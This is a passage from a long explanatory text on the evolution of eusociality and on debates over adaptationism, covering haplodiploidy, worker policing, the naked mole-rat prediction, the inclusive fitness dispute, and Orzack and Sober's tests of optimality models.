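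### Why the haplodiploidy hypothesis lost ground

Termites have ordinary two-parent inheritance, so full siblings are related by ½, yet termites form large colonies with both male and female workers. Naked mole-rats, which are mammals, have similar colonies. *The evolution of non-reproductive workers in insect colonies with haplodiploid genetics* estimates that eusociality evolved roughly 10 to 20 times, about half of them in species without haplodiploidy. The count depends on how biologists define eusociality, but the earlier ratio of eleven origins in haplodiploid species to one in other species no longer holds.

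Half is still a large share for haplodiploid animals, but the Hymenoptera have other features that could make helping more likely. Many build nests, defend them with stings and bring food to their young. *Gene dynamics of haplodiploidy favor eusociality in the Hymenoptera* notes that workers may be female simply because mothers already cared for the young. All Hymenoptera are haplodiploid, so comparing them with each other can't show which feature mattered.

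Multiple mating was another problem for the hypothesis, because it removes the high relatedness the hypothesis depends on. The table shows a worker's average relatedness to other members of her colony if the queen uses sperm from all her mates equally.

| Males the queen mated with | Sisters | Brothers | Other workers' sons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
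| 10 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

Honeybee queens often mate with ten or more males, so their workers are much less closely related to their sisters than they would be to their own offspring.

In 2008, William Hughes and colleagues used data on 267 species to reconstruct the mating habits of the ancestors of eusocial ants, bees and wasps. They concluded that in all eight eusocial lineages they examined, females mated with a single male when eusociality arose. Multiple mating evolved later. By then, workers may have been so specialised that they could no longer breed successfully on their own, so they would have given up little by helping.

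This finding supports the monogamy hypothesis, which Jacobus Boomsma developed. When parents mate for life, a full sibling is worth as much genetically as an offspring, with or without haplodiploidy. As *Extraordinary siblings* explains, suitable ecological conditions can then lead some offspring to stay and help. For example, a safe nest might let a helper raise slightly more siblings there than offspring elsewhere. The hypothesis covers termites as well as ants. However, the result from all eight lineages would be weaker evidence for it if their solitary relatives also usually mated once. Trivers and Hare thought multiple mating was uncommon in insects generally, though they had few data.

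Haplodiploidy may still have had a smaller effect. Rautiala, Helanterä and Puurtinen (2019), in *Extended haplodiploidy hypothesis*, argue that it can make females lose less fitness by helping than males do when helpers influence the sex of the young that will breed. This might help explain why workers are female, but the effect requires that helpers already exist.

### Workers that destroy each other's eggs

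Workers in many of these species cannot mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs that become males. The table shows when their sisters should tolerate this. A worker is more closely related to another worker's son than to a brother if the queen mated once, but less closely related if the queen mated with more than two males. Francis Ratnieks showed in 1988 that in the second case selection should favour workers that stop each other from reproducing, a behaviour he called worker policing.

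Ratnieks and Kirk Visscher reported the next year that honeybee workers removed eggs laid by other workers much faster than eggs laid by the queen. In 2006 Tom Wenseleers and Ratnieks compared many species of ants, bees and wasps. As the theory had predicted, policing was more common in species where workers were more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons, and workers in those species produced fewer of the males.

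Policing may also evolve for reasons other than relatedness. Workers that remove male eggs save the food those males would have eaten, and European hornets police each other even though their queens usually mate once. The comparative result therefore supports a tendency but does not show that relatedness explains every case.

In another study from 2006, Wenseleers and Ratnieks examined nine wasp species and the honeybee. Fewer workers tried to lay eggs in species where policing was more effective. After the queen died, fewer did so in species where workers were more closely related. Much of the workers' restraint in colonies with a queen thus seems to depend on policing. Very few honeybee workers lay eggs while the queen is alive, although a biologist who considered only relatedness would have expected them to show the least restraint.

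### Alexander's hypothetical mammal

Alexander thought Hamilton's followers paid too much attention to relatedness. In 1974 he argued that ecological conditions mattered too, especially protected nests in which parents could manipulate their offspring into becoming workers (Gadagkar 2021, *The Unlikely Stardom of the Naked Mole Rat*). Critics asked why birds and mammals, which also care for their young, had not become eusocial. Alexander responded by working out what a eusocial vertebrate would be like.

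In *The Predictive Power of Evolutionary Biology and the Discovery of Eusociality* (1997), Stanton Braude lists twelve features of the imagined animal. Its nest, like the logs some termites live in, would be safe, expandable and close to plentiful food that the animal could gather with little risk. Logs are too small for a colony of vertebrates, so the animal would live underground. It would probably be a mammal, specifically a rodent, and it would eat large roots and tubers. A predator such as a snake could enter the burrow, but a few defenders could stop it. The animal would live in hard clay soil in Africa's open woodland or scrub, in a tropical region with alternating wet and dry seasons.

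Alexander described this animal in lectures at several American universities in 1975 and 1976. At one of them, in Flagstaff, Arizona, the mammalogist Terry Vaughan told him that he had given a "perfect description" of the naked mole-rat. Biologists knew about the mole-rat's burrows and physiology, but not its social life. In 1981, Jennifer Jarvis reported that it lives in colonies with a breeding queen and non-breeding workers.

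Few predictions in evolutionary biology are this specific, but the twelve features are not independent successes. A tropical climate with a dry season suggests both large tubers and hard soil, and an animal that digs for tubers is quite likely to be a rodent. Most of the list describes where the animal lives, which biologists already knew for the naked mole-rat. The new and risky prediction was that such an animal would be eusocial.

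Braude's account also appeared about twenty years after the lectures. A dated list from before Alexander's conversation with Vaughan would be stronger evidence that he predicted every part in advance. One success also does not show how often similar animals are not eusocial. The Damaraland mole-rat, which many biologists also call eusocial, lives in sandy soil, so hard clay is evidently not necessary.

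Alexander's successful prediction supports the idea that safe nests and concentrated food favour helping. These conditions affect the benefit (*b*) and cost (*c*) of helping in Hamilton's rule. We learn little from them about relatedness, and the naked mole-rat is evidence against the idea that eusociality requires haplodiploidy.

### The attack on inclusive fitness

The haplodiploidy hypothesis proposes only one reason why *r* might be unusually high, so its decline does not refute Hamilton's rule. A termite can gain by helping siblings related by ½ if the benefit is large enough. But this flexibility makes the rule hard to test, because if nobody measures *b* and *c*, a biologist can always suppose that they had the right values. Split sex ratios and policing are better evidence because they depend on how workers respond to differences in relatedness, though costs and benefits may still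 vary between colonies and species.

In 2010 Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and Edward Wilson argued in *Nature* that biologists should abandon inclusive fitness as an explanation of eusociality. Twenty years earlier, Wilson had co-written the textbook that cautiously favoured that explanation. A 2011 reply led by Patrick Abbot had 137 signatories, which shows how unpopular the attack was among specialists but does not settle the arguments.

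Nowak and colleagues objected on mathematical grounds that inclusive fitness works only under restrictive assumptions, such as weak selection and effects that add together. The signatories replied that these assumptions belong to particular models and that the theory is as general as natural selection.

Both claims can be right, depending on how we define *b* and *c*. Suppose two relatives with *r* = ½ can each guard a nest at a cost of 1. Each gains 3 if both guard, but neither gains anything if only one does. When the gene for guarding is rare, a carrier's partner also carries it half the time, so the carrier gains 1.5 on average for a cost of 1, and guarding spreads. The rule wrongly predicts that guarding won't evolve if we take *b* from the case of a lone guard, which gives its partner no benefit, so the critics were right that a simple calculation with fixed payoffs can fail. The rule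 gives the right answer if we define *b* and *c* as average effects in the population, but these averages can change as guarding becomes more common.

They also argued that the theory had produced little of empirical value. The signatories pointed to successful research on topics such as sex allocation and policing, and they had much the stronger case on this point. *Altruism and energy flow in dynamic beehive models* (2025) describes later work in which Nowak and Benjamin Allen contended that such phenomena were not relevant to eusociality. Sex ratios in existing colonies do test whether relatedness affects selection on workers, although they don't show how the first colonies arose. Hughes and colleagues' study of ancestral mating bears directly on that question.

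Nowak and colleagues also cited the failure of the haplodiploidy hypothesis. The signatories replied that inclusive fitness theory does not depend on it. High relatedness makes helping more likely, but it is not enough unless the help greatly benefits the relative or only slightly reduces the helper's own reproduction. The theory is therefore consistent with the many closely related animals that do not help each other.

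The critics' model followed a gene that makes daughters stay in their mother's nest. The gene spreads if even a small group of helpers greatly improves the queen's survival and egg-laying. Nowak and colleagues concluded that relatedness is a result of eusociality, not a cause. The signatories objected that the model did not vary relatedness, so it could not show that relatedness was unimportant. Bourke reports that Xiaoyun Liao and colleagues checked this in 2015 and found that the model did not support the critics' conclusion. The model does show that ecological benefits can be decisive, which is compatible with Hamilton's rule.

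Wilson and Nowak then offered another explanation of the female bias in ants. Young ant queens are much larger than males because they carry the reserves for founding a colony. Wilson and Nowak argued that if most ants mate only once, colonies should produce equal numbers of each sex to avoid wasting males, and so invest more in females. Bourke replied that selection does not minimise the number of unmated males. By Fisher's argument, a queen in a population with equal numbers of each sex would gain by producing more males, because they are smaller, even if many never mated. Wilson and Nowak's explanation can account for a female-biased average, but not for colonies that specialise in one sex according to their workers' relatedness.

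### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Biologists still disagree about the mathematics. In *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, van Veelen (2025) tries to settle how general the rule is by proposing a set of nested rules. The simple ones apply when effects add together, and the more complicated ones allow for other ways fitness can depend on behaviour. In the guarding example, a more complicated rule could include a separate term for the benefit that arises only when both relatives guard. The nested rules show which assumptions a biologist has to check before using *rb* > *c*.

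A different objection, from Lutz Fromhage and colleagues, is that inclusive fitness leaves out the effects of other individuals' behaviour, and so cannot explain extreme cases such as sterile termite workers. They propose "folk inclusive fitness", which also counts the fitness an individual gains or loses because of its social partners.

In one of their examples, animals breed in pairs, and one member has two offspring if the other helps and none otherwise. If we leave out all offspring that depend on help, breeding scores 0 and helping scores 2*r*, so an animal free to choose should prefer to help any relative. Wild and West agree that this conclusion is wrong, but argue that the calculation rests on a misreading of Hamilton's definition, which leaves out only the effects of partners that behave differently from the population average. Help is normal in this species, so the breeder's two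 offspring count. Breeding then scores 2 and is better than helping unless the partners are genetically identical. Wild and West also argue that folk inclusive fitness cannot by itself predict the direction of selection, and that where it seemed to give the right answer, two errors had cancelled out.

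## Gould and Lewontin's critique, and how adaptationism can be tested

Most of the disputes described so far concern particular predictions, but the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould and the geneticist Richard Lewontin attacked the method itself in *The spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian paradigm* (1979).

The title refers to St Mark's Basilica in Venice, whose domes rest on round arches. Where two arches meet at a corner, they leave a tapering triangular space called a spandrel. Any dome built on round arches will have spandrels, but the mosaics in St Mark's fill them so well that a visitor might think the architect designed the arches to frame the mosaics. Gould and Lewontin thought that many biologists made the same kind of mistake, and compared them to Dr Pangloss, a character in Voltaire's *Candide* who finds a good purpose in everything.

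Gould, in *The Pattern of Life's History*, said that he wrote virtually all of the paper and that its target was "panadaptationism", the view that selection accounts for every feature of an organism's form. He never denied that selection occurs. The paper makes several complaints about how biologists use selection to explain traits, and some have better answers than others.

### Splitting an animal into traits

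Gould and Lewontin complained that biologists divide an organism into traits and then explain each one as if selection had shaped it separately. The human chin, for example, may simply result from two parts of the lower jaw growing at different rates, in which case it needs no purpose of its own.

Behaviours can be linked in the same way. Suppose a gene makes male birds more aggressive. They drive off more rivals, which gains them three offspring, but they also attack their mates, which loses them one. Selection favours the gene because of the net gain of two. A biologist who studied only the attacks on mates would look for an advantage that those attacks don't have.

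Mayr (1983), in *How to Carry Out the Adaptationist Program?*, agreed that it would be absurd to split an organism into ever smaller parts and find a purpose for each. But he blamed this on careless use of the method, since most biologists knew that selection acts on whole genotypes. He still recommended starting with individual traits and considering larger parts of the organism only if that fails. With this approach, a biologist who finds a plausible advantage for one trait may stop there and never check what the trait is linked to.

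John Maynard Smith had offered another defence in 1978. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought a good fit between a trait and its current function justified assuming that selection had acted directly on the trait. This is reasonable for a complicated organ such as the eye, but less convincing for a single number such as a sex ratio, which could match a prediction for other reasons.

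### By-products, chance and limits on development

Gould and Lewontin thought that biologists neglected the possibility that a trait is a spandrel, meaning a by-product rather than an adaptation. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of the female orgasm. Donald Symons proposed in 1979 that it exists because selection strongly favoured orgasm in males. The tissue responsible forms in the embryo long before the sexes diverge, so females have it too. The rival explanation is that selection favoured the trait in females directly. Elisabeth Lloyd's 2005 review of the evidence supported Symons.

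Mayr replied that Gould and Lewontin's alternatives all depend on selection in the end. Mammal embryos still form gill arches, for instance, because these were useful to remote ancestors and have since become part of how the embryo develops. This is a fair point about by-products, since selection usually shaped the trait they accompany. But it doesn't help someone who wants to predict a behaviour from the advantage the behaviour itself brings.

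Traits can also arise by chance, through genetic drift. Drift is random change in how common the variants of a gene are, and it is strongest in small populations. Biologists can detect selection by comparing the data with what chance would produce. For example, some changes in DNA alter a protein and others don't, and a difference in how fast the two kinds accumulate is evidence that selection has acted on the protein. Mayr was therefore too pessimistic in thinking that nobody could ever prove that a trait had arisen by chance. Biologists don't have to follow his advice to try every selective explanation first and attribute only the remainder to chance.

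Gould and Lewontin also argued that biologists underestimated how far development limits the forms an animal can take. Maynard Smith replied that optimality models already include such limits, because every model has to list the available strategies. The encyclopedia cites a further reply from Parker and Maynard Smith's *Optimality theory in evolutionary biology* (1990), that new mutations remove genetic obstacles over time. This is also the main defence of the phenotypic gambit.

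Neither reply fully answers the complaint. A model that identifies the best strategy from a list can't explain why the list is so short. If an ancestral bird could lay only one or two eggs, selection might explain why it laid two, but a biologist would need to study its development to explain why it couldn't lay five. Roger Sansom suggested measuring the influence of a constraint by comparing lineages with and without it.

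### Replacing a failed explanation

Gould and Lewontin ridiculed biologists who try another adaptive explanation when one fails. Mayr answered that all scientists try another hypothesis when one fails. Researchers studying how birds navigate, for example, investigated the sun, the stars, magnetism and smell in turn, and nobody thought this improper.

The comparison works only if each new explanation faces a serious test. A researcher can hide the sun from a bird to find out whether the bird uses it. But if a biologist tests adaptive explanations so loosely that a false one has a 10 per cent chance of passing, at least one of ten false explanations will pass about 65 per cent of the time. Mayr's rule makes this worse, because it lets the biologist try as many adaptive explanations as they can think of and consider chance only after all of them have failed.

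Trade-offs make it especially easy to replace a failed adaptive explanation with another. Gould and Lewontin complained that biologists accepted trade-offs as the only limit on perfection, so that even a suboptimal trait counted as a product of adaptation. For example, biologists proposed various trade-offs to explain small clutches, but only some had independent support.

### Plausible stories

The hardest of Gould and Lewontin's complaints to answer is that biologists accept stories because they sound plausible. A giraffe's long neck lets it reach high leaves, but males also fight with their necks, and we can't tell from the neck's length alone which advantage mattered. Mayr said that a biologist can show that selection is the probable cause of a feature by showing that selection would favour it, but both explanations of the giraffe's neck meet that standard.

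One of Gould and Lewontin's examples was an experiment in which David Barash placed a stuffed male near the nests of two pairs of bluebirds, once before the females laid and twice afterwards. The resident males became less aggressive each time. Barash explained this as an adaptation, because a rival male can father some of the chicks only before the eggs are laid. Gould and Lewontin pointed out that the males might have learned that the stuffed male was harmless. Barash could have tested this by showing it to other males for the first time after their mates had laid.

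This criticism shows that Barash's experiment was inadequate, but the simple remedy shows that biologists can test such explanations. Mayr gave better examples. Fleas have bristles and spines that help them cling to their hosts. Robert Traub found that unrelated fleas living on the same kind of host had evolved similar bristles. He could also glance at an unfamiliar flea and correctly describe some features of its host's hair, which he could not have done with an explanation that merely sounded plausible.

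### Testing a model and testing the programme

Even a careful test of one explanation provides little evidence about whether selection generally produces the best available traits. An optimality model assumes that it does, and adds assumptions about the currency, the strategies and the constraints. If the prediction fails, at least one of these assumptions is wrong, but the result doesn't show which. A biologist can always keep the general assumption and change another, as Cowie did when he added energy expenditure to his model of foraging great tits.

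Many biologists thought this was the right approach. Maynard Smith argued in 1978 that they were using optimality models to test particular assumptions about an animal, not whether animals are optimal. He had a point, because we can learn a great deal from a model about what limits an animal even if we never question selection. But the models' successes then aren't evidence that selection is sufficient, because we would never have counted their failures against it.

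In *Optimality Models and the Test of Adaptationism* (1994), Orzack and Sober answered the criticism, sometimes made, that adaptationism is untestable. They replied that the same argument would make pluralism untestable. Pluralism is the view that several forces besides selection have contributed significantly to evolution, and its supporters can invent untested stories about drift or development just as easily. Orzack and Sober proposed judging each model as it stands and then counting how often the models succeed.

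### Orzack and Sober's test

Orzack and Sober distinguished three claims about a trait. The weakest is that selection played some role in its evolution, and a stronger one is that selection was an important cause. The strongest is that selection is enough to explain the trait and that the trait is locally optimal, meaning better than the alternatives realistically available to the population.

An example shows how these claims differ. Suppose a gene variant gives its carriers a fitness advantage *s* of 0.01 per cent. The strength of selection relative to drift depends on 2*Ns*, where *N* is roughly the number of breeding animals. With 100 animals, 2*Ns* is 0.02, and selection occurs but the variant's fate depends almost entirely on drift. With 5,000 animals, 2*Ns* is 1, and a biologist who ignored either selection or drift would make poor predictions. With a million, 2*Ns* is 200, and a biologist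 may need to consider only selection, if nothing else interferes.

Orzack and Sober call a model that includes only selection a "censored" model. They count selection as sufficient if adding drift, mutation, migration or genetic constraints would not significantly improve the model's predictions. They define adaptationism as the claim that selection is sufficient in this sense for most traits above the molecular level.

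They require each study to measure how closely the model's numerical predictions fit the data. Biologists often check only the direction of an effect or judge the fit by eye, which can lead them to disagree about the same data, as they did about Werren's figures for *Nasonia*, the wasp whose second foundresses lay more sons. Randy Thornhill and John Alcock wrote that the figures fitted the theory with "incredible precision", while Egbert Leigh saw "a great deal of scatter". Robert Trivers invited readers to notice the close fit, but his graph left out some of the data that fitted worst.

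The result also depends on the choice of statistical test. Hamilton's simple formula predicts no sons from a lone foundress. On a standard goodness-of-fit test, a single son then makes the measured misfit infinite, even if the formula predicts well for larger groups. A correlation between predicted and observed sex ratios would penalise the error much less. Orzack and Sober had no general solution and asked only that researchers state which test they used, so that others could apply the same one.

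They also require researchers to measure individuals repeatedly, because an average can match the prediction even when no individual does. If two foundresses with equal broods share each host, Hamilton's original formula predicts 25 per cent sons. A population in which half the females lay 15 per cent sons and half lay 35 per cent would have that average, but a female that laid 25 per cent sons there would be almost 3 per cent fitter than either kind. Selection would therefore favour such a female, and if none ever appears, something other than selection may be preventing it.

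The table shows what Orzack and Sober would conclude from different results.

| Result | What it supports |
|---|---|
| The model gets neither the value nor the direction right | At most, selection played some role |
| The direction is right but the value is wrong | Selection was important |
| The average is right, but nobody compared individuals | Selection was important |
| The average is right, but individuals differ in how well they fit | Selection was important |
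| The value is right and individuals fit it equally well | Selection is sufficient and the trait is locally optimal |

### Two wasps that met the requirements

Orzack and Sober looked at hundreds of tests of optimality models, including work in seven leading journals. They found only two sets of studies with the measurements they required.

Female *Sphex* digger wasps either dig a burrow or enter an existing one. In New Hampshire, the model of this behaviour fitted well, and individual females did not differ significantly in how often they did each. Orzack and Sober therefore considered it reasonable to call the behaviour optimal in that population.

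The New Hampshire result is weaker than it sounds, because a female makes only about 12 of these decisions in her six-week life. Even if two females each dig half the time on average, there is a better than even chance that their totals will differ by two or more. A study that follows many females can detect smaller differences than comparing two can, but it could still miss real ones. Orzack and Sober themselves warned that too few measurements make animals look more alike than they are and so favour the optimality model.

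The other studies, by Steven Orzack and his colleagues, tested *Nasonia* more thoroughly. They bred 12 strains from one wild population, each descended from a single female. Because members of a strain share most of their genes, consistent differences between strains raised in the same conditions are probably heritable. The researchers measured how many sons females laid when alone, when using a host that another female had already parasitised, and when laying alongside different numbers of other females.

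Most strains changed their sex ratios in the predicted direction, but some did not, and the strains differed significantly in how well they fitted the theory. For females laying in groups, the researchers calculated a rank correlation for each strain. This measures only whether the sex ratios rise and fall in the same order as the predictions, so a strain that laid far too few sons could still score a perfect 1. Even so, no strain had a correlation statistically compatible with 0.95. Chance variation between broods also lowers these correlations, so the differences between strains are more informative than the failure to reach 0.95.

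Orzack and Sober concluded that selection was an important influence on these sex ratios but had not made them optimal. They thought the wasps' genetics had probably prevented selection from reaching the optimum, though this was unproven. If so, the phenotypic gambit would fail here. Selection for an exact ratio may instead be too weak to remove the differences, as the calculations for fig wasps suggest. In either case, a biologist who knew only the optimal sex ratio could predict how these wasps generally respond to rivals but not what a particular female would do.

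A revised model might still explain the differences, for example if strains with different lifetime egg supplies have different best sex ratios. Orzack and Sober would accept such a revision if there were independent evidence for the new constraint and the revised model then fitted every strain equally well. They objected only to calling the trait optimal without explaining the differences.

### Whether the test measures the right thing

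Robert Brandon and Mark Rausher objected in 1996 that whether a trait is locally optimal is a separate question from whether selection was important in its evolution. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, they concluded that biologists should not use optimality models to test how important selection was. They also disputed how Orzack and Sober compare the accuracy of models with and without influences other than selection.

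In the zebra example, the fastest animals carry two different alleles and can't breed true. Selection may be the only force that determines how common each allele is, even though many of the zebras are slower than the fastest. Orzack and Sober agree that selection can be the only cause of evolution when no optimum exists. But their final count would record only how often traits are optimal, so a low count would not show that selection is usually weak.

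A trait can also pass the test without having been optimised. Orzack and Sober suggested that the human sex ratio probably passes, because it is close to even at the age when people start having children and comparisons of families have found no genetic differences in it. But equal segregation of the sex chromosomes would also produce a nearly even ratio in every family. Orzack and Sober replied that more boys than girls are born, which equal segregation alone would not explain. This makes their interpretation possible, but it is not strong evidence that selection set the ratio.

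Godfrey-Smith (2001), in *Three Kinds of Adaptationism*, disagreed with Orzack and Sober about mixed populations. In the hawk–dove example, 40 per cent of animals might always play hawk, or every animal might play hawk 40 per cent of the time. Orzack and Sober count only the second arrangement as optimal, because in the first the animals differ for reasons that selection doesn't explain. Godfrey-Smith does not count the first arrangement against adaptationism, since selection still produced the stable mix. His view is enough for predicting how a population behaves, but predicting what one animal will do requires the stricter standard.

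Godfrey-Smith also suggested comparing models of similar complexity, to make the test fairer. A model that includes drift and genetics as well as selection usually has more adjustable parameters, so it can fit the data better without being closer to the truth. One model might describe selection in great detail, while another might describe it more simply and use the remaining parameters for drift or genetic constraints.

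Novick, in *One Kind of Adaptationism*, argues that even an optimality model that fits perfectly explains only why a trait beat its competitors, not how the trait became available. Suppose that a trait requires two mutations, each harmful alone but helpful in combination. In a small, isolated group, drift might make the first mutation common despite its harm. If the second then arose, selection would favour the combination, and migrants could carry it to the rest of the species. An optimality model would correctly predict that the best trait wins, without including the drift that helped make the trait available.

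### Which traits to count

Orzack and Sober thought that 40 or 50 suitable studies might settle the matter, and that biologists might complete them within ten years. They would accept adaptationism if 45 of 50 traits turned out to be optimal. To organise the work, they proposed an "Adaptationism Project", modelled on the Human Genome Project but far cheaper. A Stanford Encyclopedia article written about 16 years later still described the project as future work and named only the same digger wasp and *Nasonia* studies as suitable.

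The main difficulty is picking traits at random, rather than testing enough of them, because nobody has a list of all traits. If biologists could pick 50 independent traits at random, 45 successes would suggest that between about 79 and 96 per cent of all traits are optimal. But they build optimality models for traits that they expect selection to influence strongly, such as foraging and sex ratios, so a count of existing studies would probably exaggerate how common optimality is. The encyclopedia also raises the problem of choosing species and populations. It notes that biologists accept some other generalisations, such as that almost all new species arise through geographical isolation, without anything close to a representative sample.

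It is also unclear when two traits should count separately. The *Nasonia* researchers measured three behaviours, but Orzack and Sober counted them as one trait because two were correlated. They did not know how to count two correlated traits if only one were optimal. Shared ancestry creates a similar problem, since a biologist who counted every fig wasp species separately could reach 50 cases without learning much about other animals.

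Jon Wilkins and Godfrey-Smith suggested in 2009 that the answer also depends on how wide a range of forms a biologist considers. Selection may well explain why a wasp lays 20 per cent sons rather than 30, but it is less likely to explain why no wasp is the size of a songbird, because body design rules out many forms before selection can act on them. A count based on small differences between similar animals would therefore favour adaptationism more than one that included every form an animal might have taken.

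### Three kinds of adaptationism

Godfrey-Smith argued that people on both sides of the dispute often confuse three views. Empirical adaptationism is the view that selection is so powerful and so little constrained that biologists can largely predict the results of evolution from selection alone. Explanatory adaptationism is the view that the apparent design of organisms is the most important thing for biology to explain, and that selection explains it. Methodological adaptationism is the advice that biologists should start by looking for good design, whatever they eventually find.

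Only empirical adaptationism is a claim about how often predictions from selection should succeed. Orzack and Sober tried to test something close to it with their count, to which a single study contributes one case. Whether that case is a success or a failure depends partly on what the biologist uses the model to claim, and Potochnik distinguishes weak from strong uses. The sex ratios of most *Nasonia* strains moved in the predicted direction, which supports the weak claim that the model correctly represents selection's part. The differences between strains count against the strong claim that nothing else had an important influence.

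These results hardly affect explanatory adaptationism. Godfrey-Smith's example is Richard Dawkins, who could accept the neutral theory of molecular evolution. That theory attributes most genetic variation at the molecular level to mutation and drift, which contradicts empirical adaptationism, but it isn't meant to explain how organisms come to look designed. Even if selection accounted for only 1 per cent of molecular changes, Dawkins could say that this was the 1 per cent that mattered. But this defence gives no reason to expect that selection will predict the next trait a biologist happens to study. Godfrey-Smith thinks that Dawkins sometimes makes the broader claim too, and that Lewontin was right to object in those cases.

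Novick argues that the three views are less independent than they look, because the arguments for empirical and methodological adaptationism assume that adaptation is biology's central question. On this account, dropping that assumption leaves only modest claims that adaptationism's opponents could also accept. Novick may be right about why people become adaptationists, but the modest claims are the ones that matter for prediction. For example, whether a wasp lays the predicted number of sons doesn't depend on which biological question is most important.

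Testing methodological adaptationism requires evidence about how well research goes when biologists look for adaptations. Mayr pointed out that William Harvey discovered the circulation of the blood partly by asking why veins have valves, and he thought the same kind of question had revealed the functions of organs such as the thymus and the pituitary. Harvey worked more than two centuries before Darwin published his theory, so his success supports asking what an organ does, whether or not the question draws on natural selection. Alexander's imagined mammal is better evidence, because he used selection to work out which conditions would favour eusociality, and this directed attention to the naked mole-rat. Failed predictions can be useful too. Nonacs began to study the effect of predators on foraging because animals stayed in patches longer than the simple model predicted.

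None of this shows that looking for adaptation first is the best policy. To test that, someone would have to compare the progress of biologists who do so with the progress of those who start from development, drift or ancestry. The philosopher Philip Kitcher has argued that science may advance faster when researchers divide their effort among several approaches. If so, it would be a mistake for every biologist to adopt the same one.

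## What separated the predictions that held from those that failed

The seven sets of predictions in earlier sections are not a random sample, but we can still compare them and look for what the successes had in common.

| Prediction | Strength | What biologists measured independently | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents invest equally in sons and daughters | Exact value | The resources each sex needs, in platyfish | Most skewed populations moved towards equality, some very slowly |
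| Fewer foundresses means fewer sons | Exact value | Number of foundresses, inbreeding | Direction almost always right, with slightly too few sons |
| Mothers in good condition have more sons | Direction, and a pattern across species | Life histories, in a few species | Weak in hoofed mammals, absent in primates, disputed in humans |
| Birds lay the clutch that yields the most surviving young | Exact value | Survival of chicks and parents after brood size changed | Often too high, but closer once biologists allowed for weaker chicks or differences between parents |
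| Animals eat and move on so as to gain energy fastest | Direction and exact value | Food value, handling times, travel times | Direction usually right, exact value usually wrong |
| Animals fight and mate by evolutionarily stable strategies | Mostly direction, with some exact values | Fertilisation rates in dung flies, payoffs in spiders | Close for dung flies, mixed for digger wasps and spiders, wrong for the speckled wood butterfly |
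| Close relatedness favours helping, and workers favour sisters | Pattern across species, and an exact ratio | Relatedness | Sex ratios usually followed relatedness, but the haplodiploidy hypothesis lost support |

Predictions of direction held more often than predictions of exact values, partly because they are easier to get right. A guess about direction is right half the time, but a guess at the exact number of sons in a brood of 200 is almost never right. Failures of direction are therefore more surprising, and most of them concern mothers' condition. None of the seven predictions was mainly about circumstances the species had never encountered.

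### Simple links between trait and fitness

A biologist can work out what an extra son is worth to a fig wasp by counting the matings he wins and how many of those he takes from his brothers. An extra chick is harder to value, because it may weaken the other chicks this year and the parents for years afterwards. This may explain why the theory of local mate competition came close to the observed sex ratios while Lack's hypothesis needed several additions.

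It may also explain why two theories about the same trait, the sex ratio, performed so differently. *Constraints in the Evolution of Sex Ratio Adjustment* (West and Sheldon, 2002) left most studies of birds and mammals out of its analysis because nobody knew whether to expect more sons or more daughters. For example, if daughters inherit their mother's territory, a mother in good condition may do best with daughters, who can pass the territory on to their own young. A biologist would need detailed data on each species to know whether this outweighs a strong son's success in winning mates. West and Sheldon found only two situations in birds and mammals where the theory clearly predicted which sex parents should favour. Females with attractive mates should have more sons, and parents without helpers should have more of the sex that stays to help.

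A currency can be easy to measure and still have a complicated link to fitness. Energy gained per second, for example, leaves out the risks of starving and being eaten.

### Strong selection

Selection is usually strong far from the optimum and weak close to it, as the fig wasps' broods showed. This explains much of why predictions of direction were more accurate than predictions of exact values. In *Optimal sex allocation in a fig wasp*, Greeff and Newman (2010) found that females seemed to take account of both their own clutch size and the other female's, since a model that included both explained the data 36 times better than one with only their own. Large clutches still contained fewer sons than the optimal number, but the typical loss of fitness was only about 1 per cent.

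Even when selection is the main influence on a trait and there is plenty of genetic variation, the trait may not be optimal. *Adaptationism, Optimality Models, and Tests of Adaptive Scenarios* (2001) argues that selection often fails to produce an optimal trait when fitness depends on what others do or when the environment varies. In the hawk–dove game, for example, selection holds the population at a stable mixture of fighting and backing down, but an animal that mixes the two in the same proportions does no better than one that always fights.

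### Control over the trait

Many biologists thought that wasps adjust their sex ratios more than birds and mammals do because wasps can choose the sex of each egg. West and Sheldon tested this idea by comparing 56 species of parasitic wasp with birds, using bird data from the two situations that had a clear prediction. The wasps were all solitary, meaning that only one young can develop on each host. Females tend to lay sons on small hosts and daughters on large ones, presumably because a large body benefits a daughter more than a son.

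Some of the wasps kill or paralyse the host when they lay their eggs, so the host's size at that point shows how much food the young wasp will have. Others leave the host alive and growing, so its size at laying is a poorer guide.

| Group | Species | Average correlation with the predicted shift | Variation in sex ratio explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasps whose hosts stop growing | 28 | 0.44 | 19% |
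| Wasps whose hosts keep growing | 28 | 0.22 | 5% |
| Birds, presence of helpers | 4 | 0.40 | 16% |
| Birds, attractiveness of mate | 8 | 0.19 | 4% |

Control over sex can't explain the difference between the two groups of wasps, because both determine sex in the same way. The birds that responded to helpers did about as well as the better group of wasps, so birds did not always adjust less than wasps.

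The bird figures are much less reliable, however. The helper group had only four species, and the difference between the two groups of birds could easily be due to chance. A study needs a sample of about 120 to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the average effect in birds, and only 2 of the 17 studies that West and Sheldon used were that large. Booksmythe and colleagues later did a larger analysis and found a correlation below 0.1 for attractive mates, but the correlation disappeared when they corrected for publication bias.

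West, Shuker and Sheldon tried to make a fairer comparison in *Sex-ratio adjustment when relatives interact* (2005) by including only cases where relatives affect each other's success, either by competing for mates or food or by helping. Animals adjusted their sex ratios more in response to competition between relatives than to help between them. But most of the vertebrate cases involved help and most of the invertebrate cases involved competition, so the stronger adjustment in invertebrates could come from better control over offspring sex or from a different kind of selection.

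In mammals, parents' control over the sex of their young may still be seriously limited. *Are there physiological constraints on maternal ability to adjust* describes the biases in mammals as unpredictable and often smaller than expected, which suggests incomplete control. But a weak benefit from biasing the sex ratio would also produce small biases, so the size of a bias doesn't show which explanation is right.

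An animal that can control a trait may not control it precisely. A fig wasp could lay almost exactly the same proportion of sons each time, but Greeff and Kjellberg report that broods usually vary more than they would if chance decided the sex of each egg. Their simulations suggest that this variation persists partly because selection against it is weak. When two females share a fig, controlling the proportion of sons more exactly raises a female's fitness by only just over 1 per cent.

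### Reliable information

West and Sheldon's preferred explanation for the difference between the two groups of wasps is that adjusting the sex ratio is advantageous only if the mother can predict what her young will experience.

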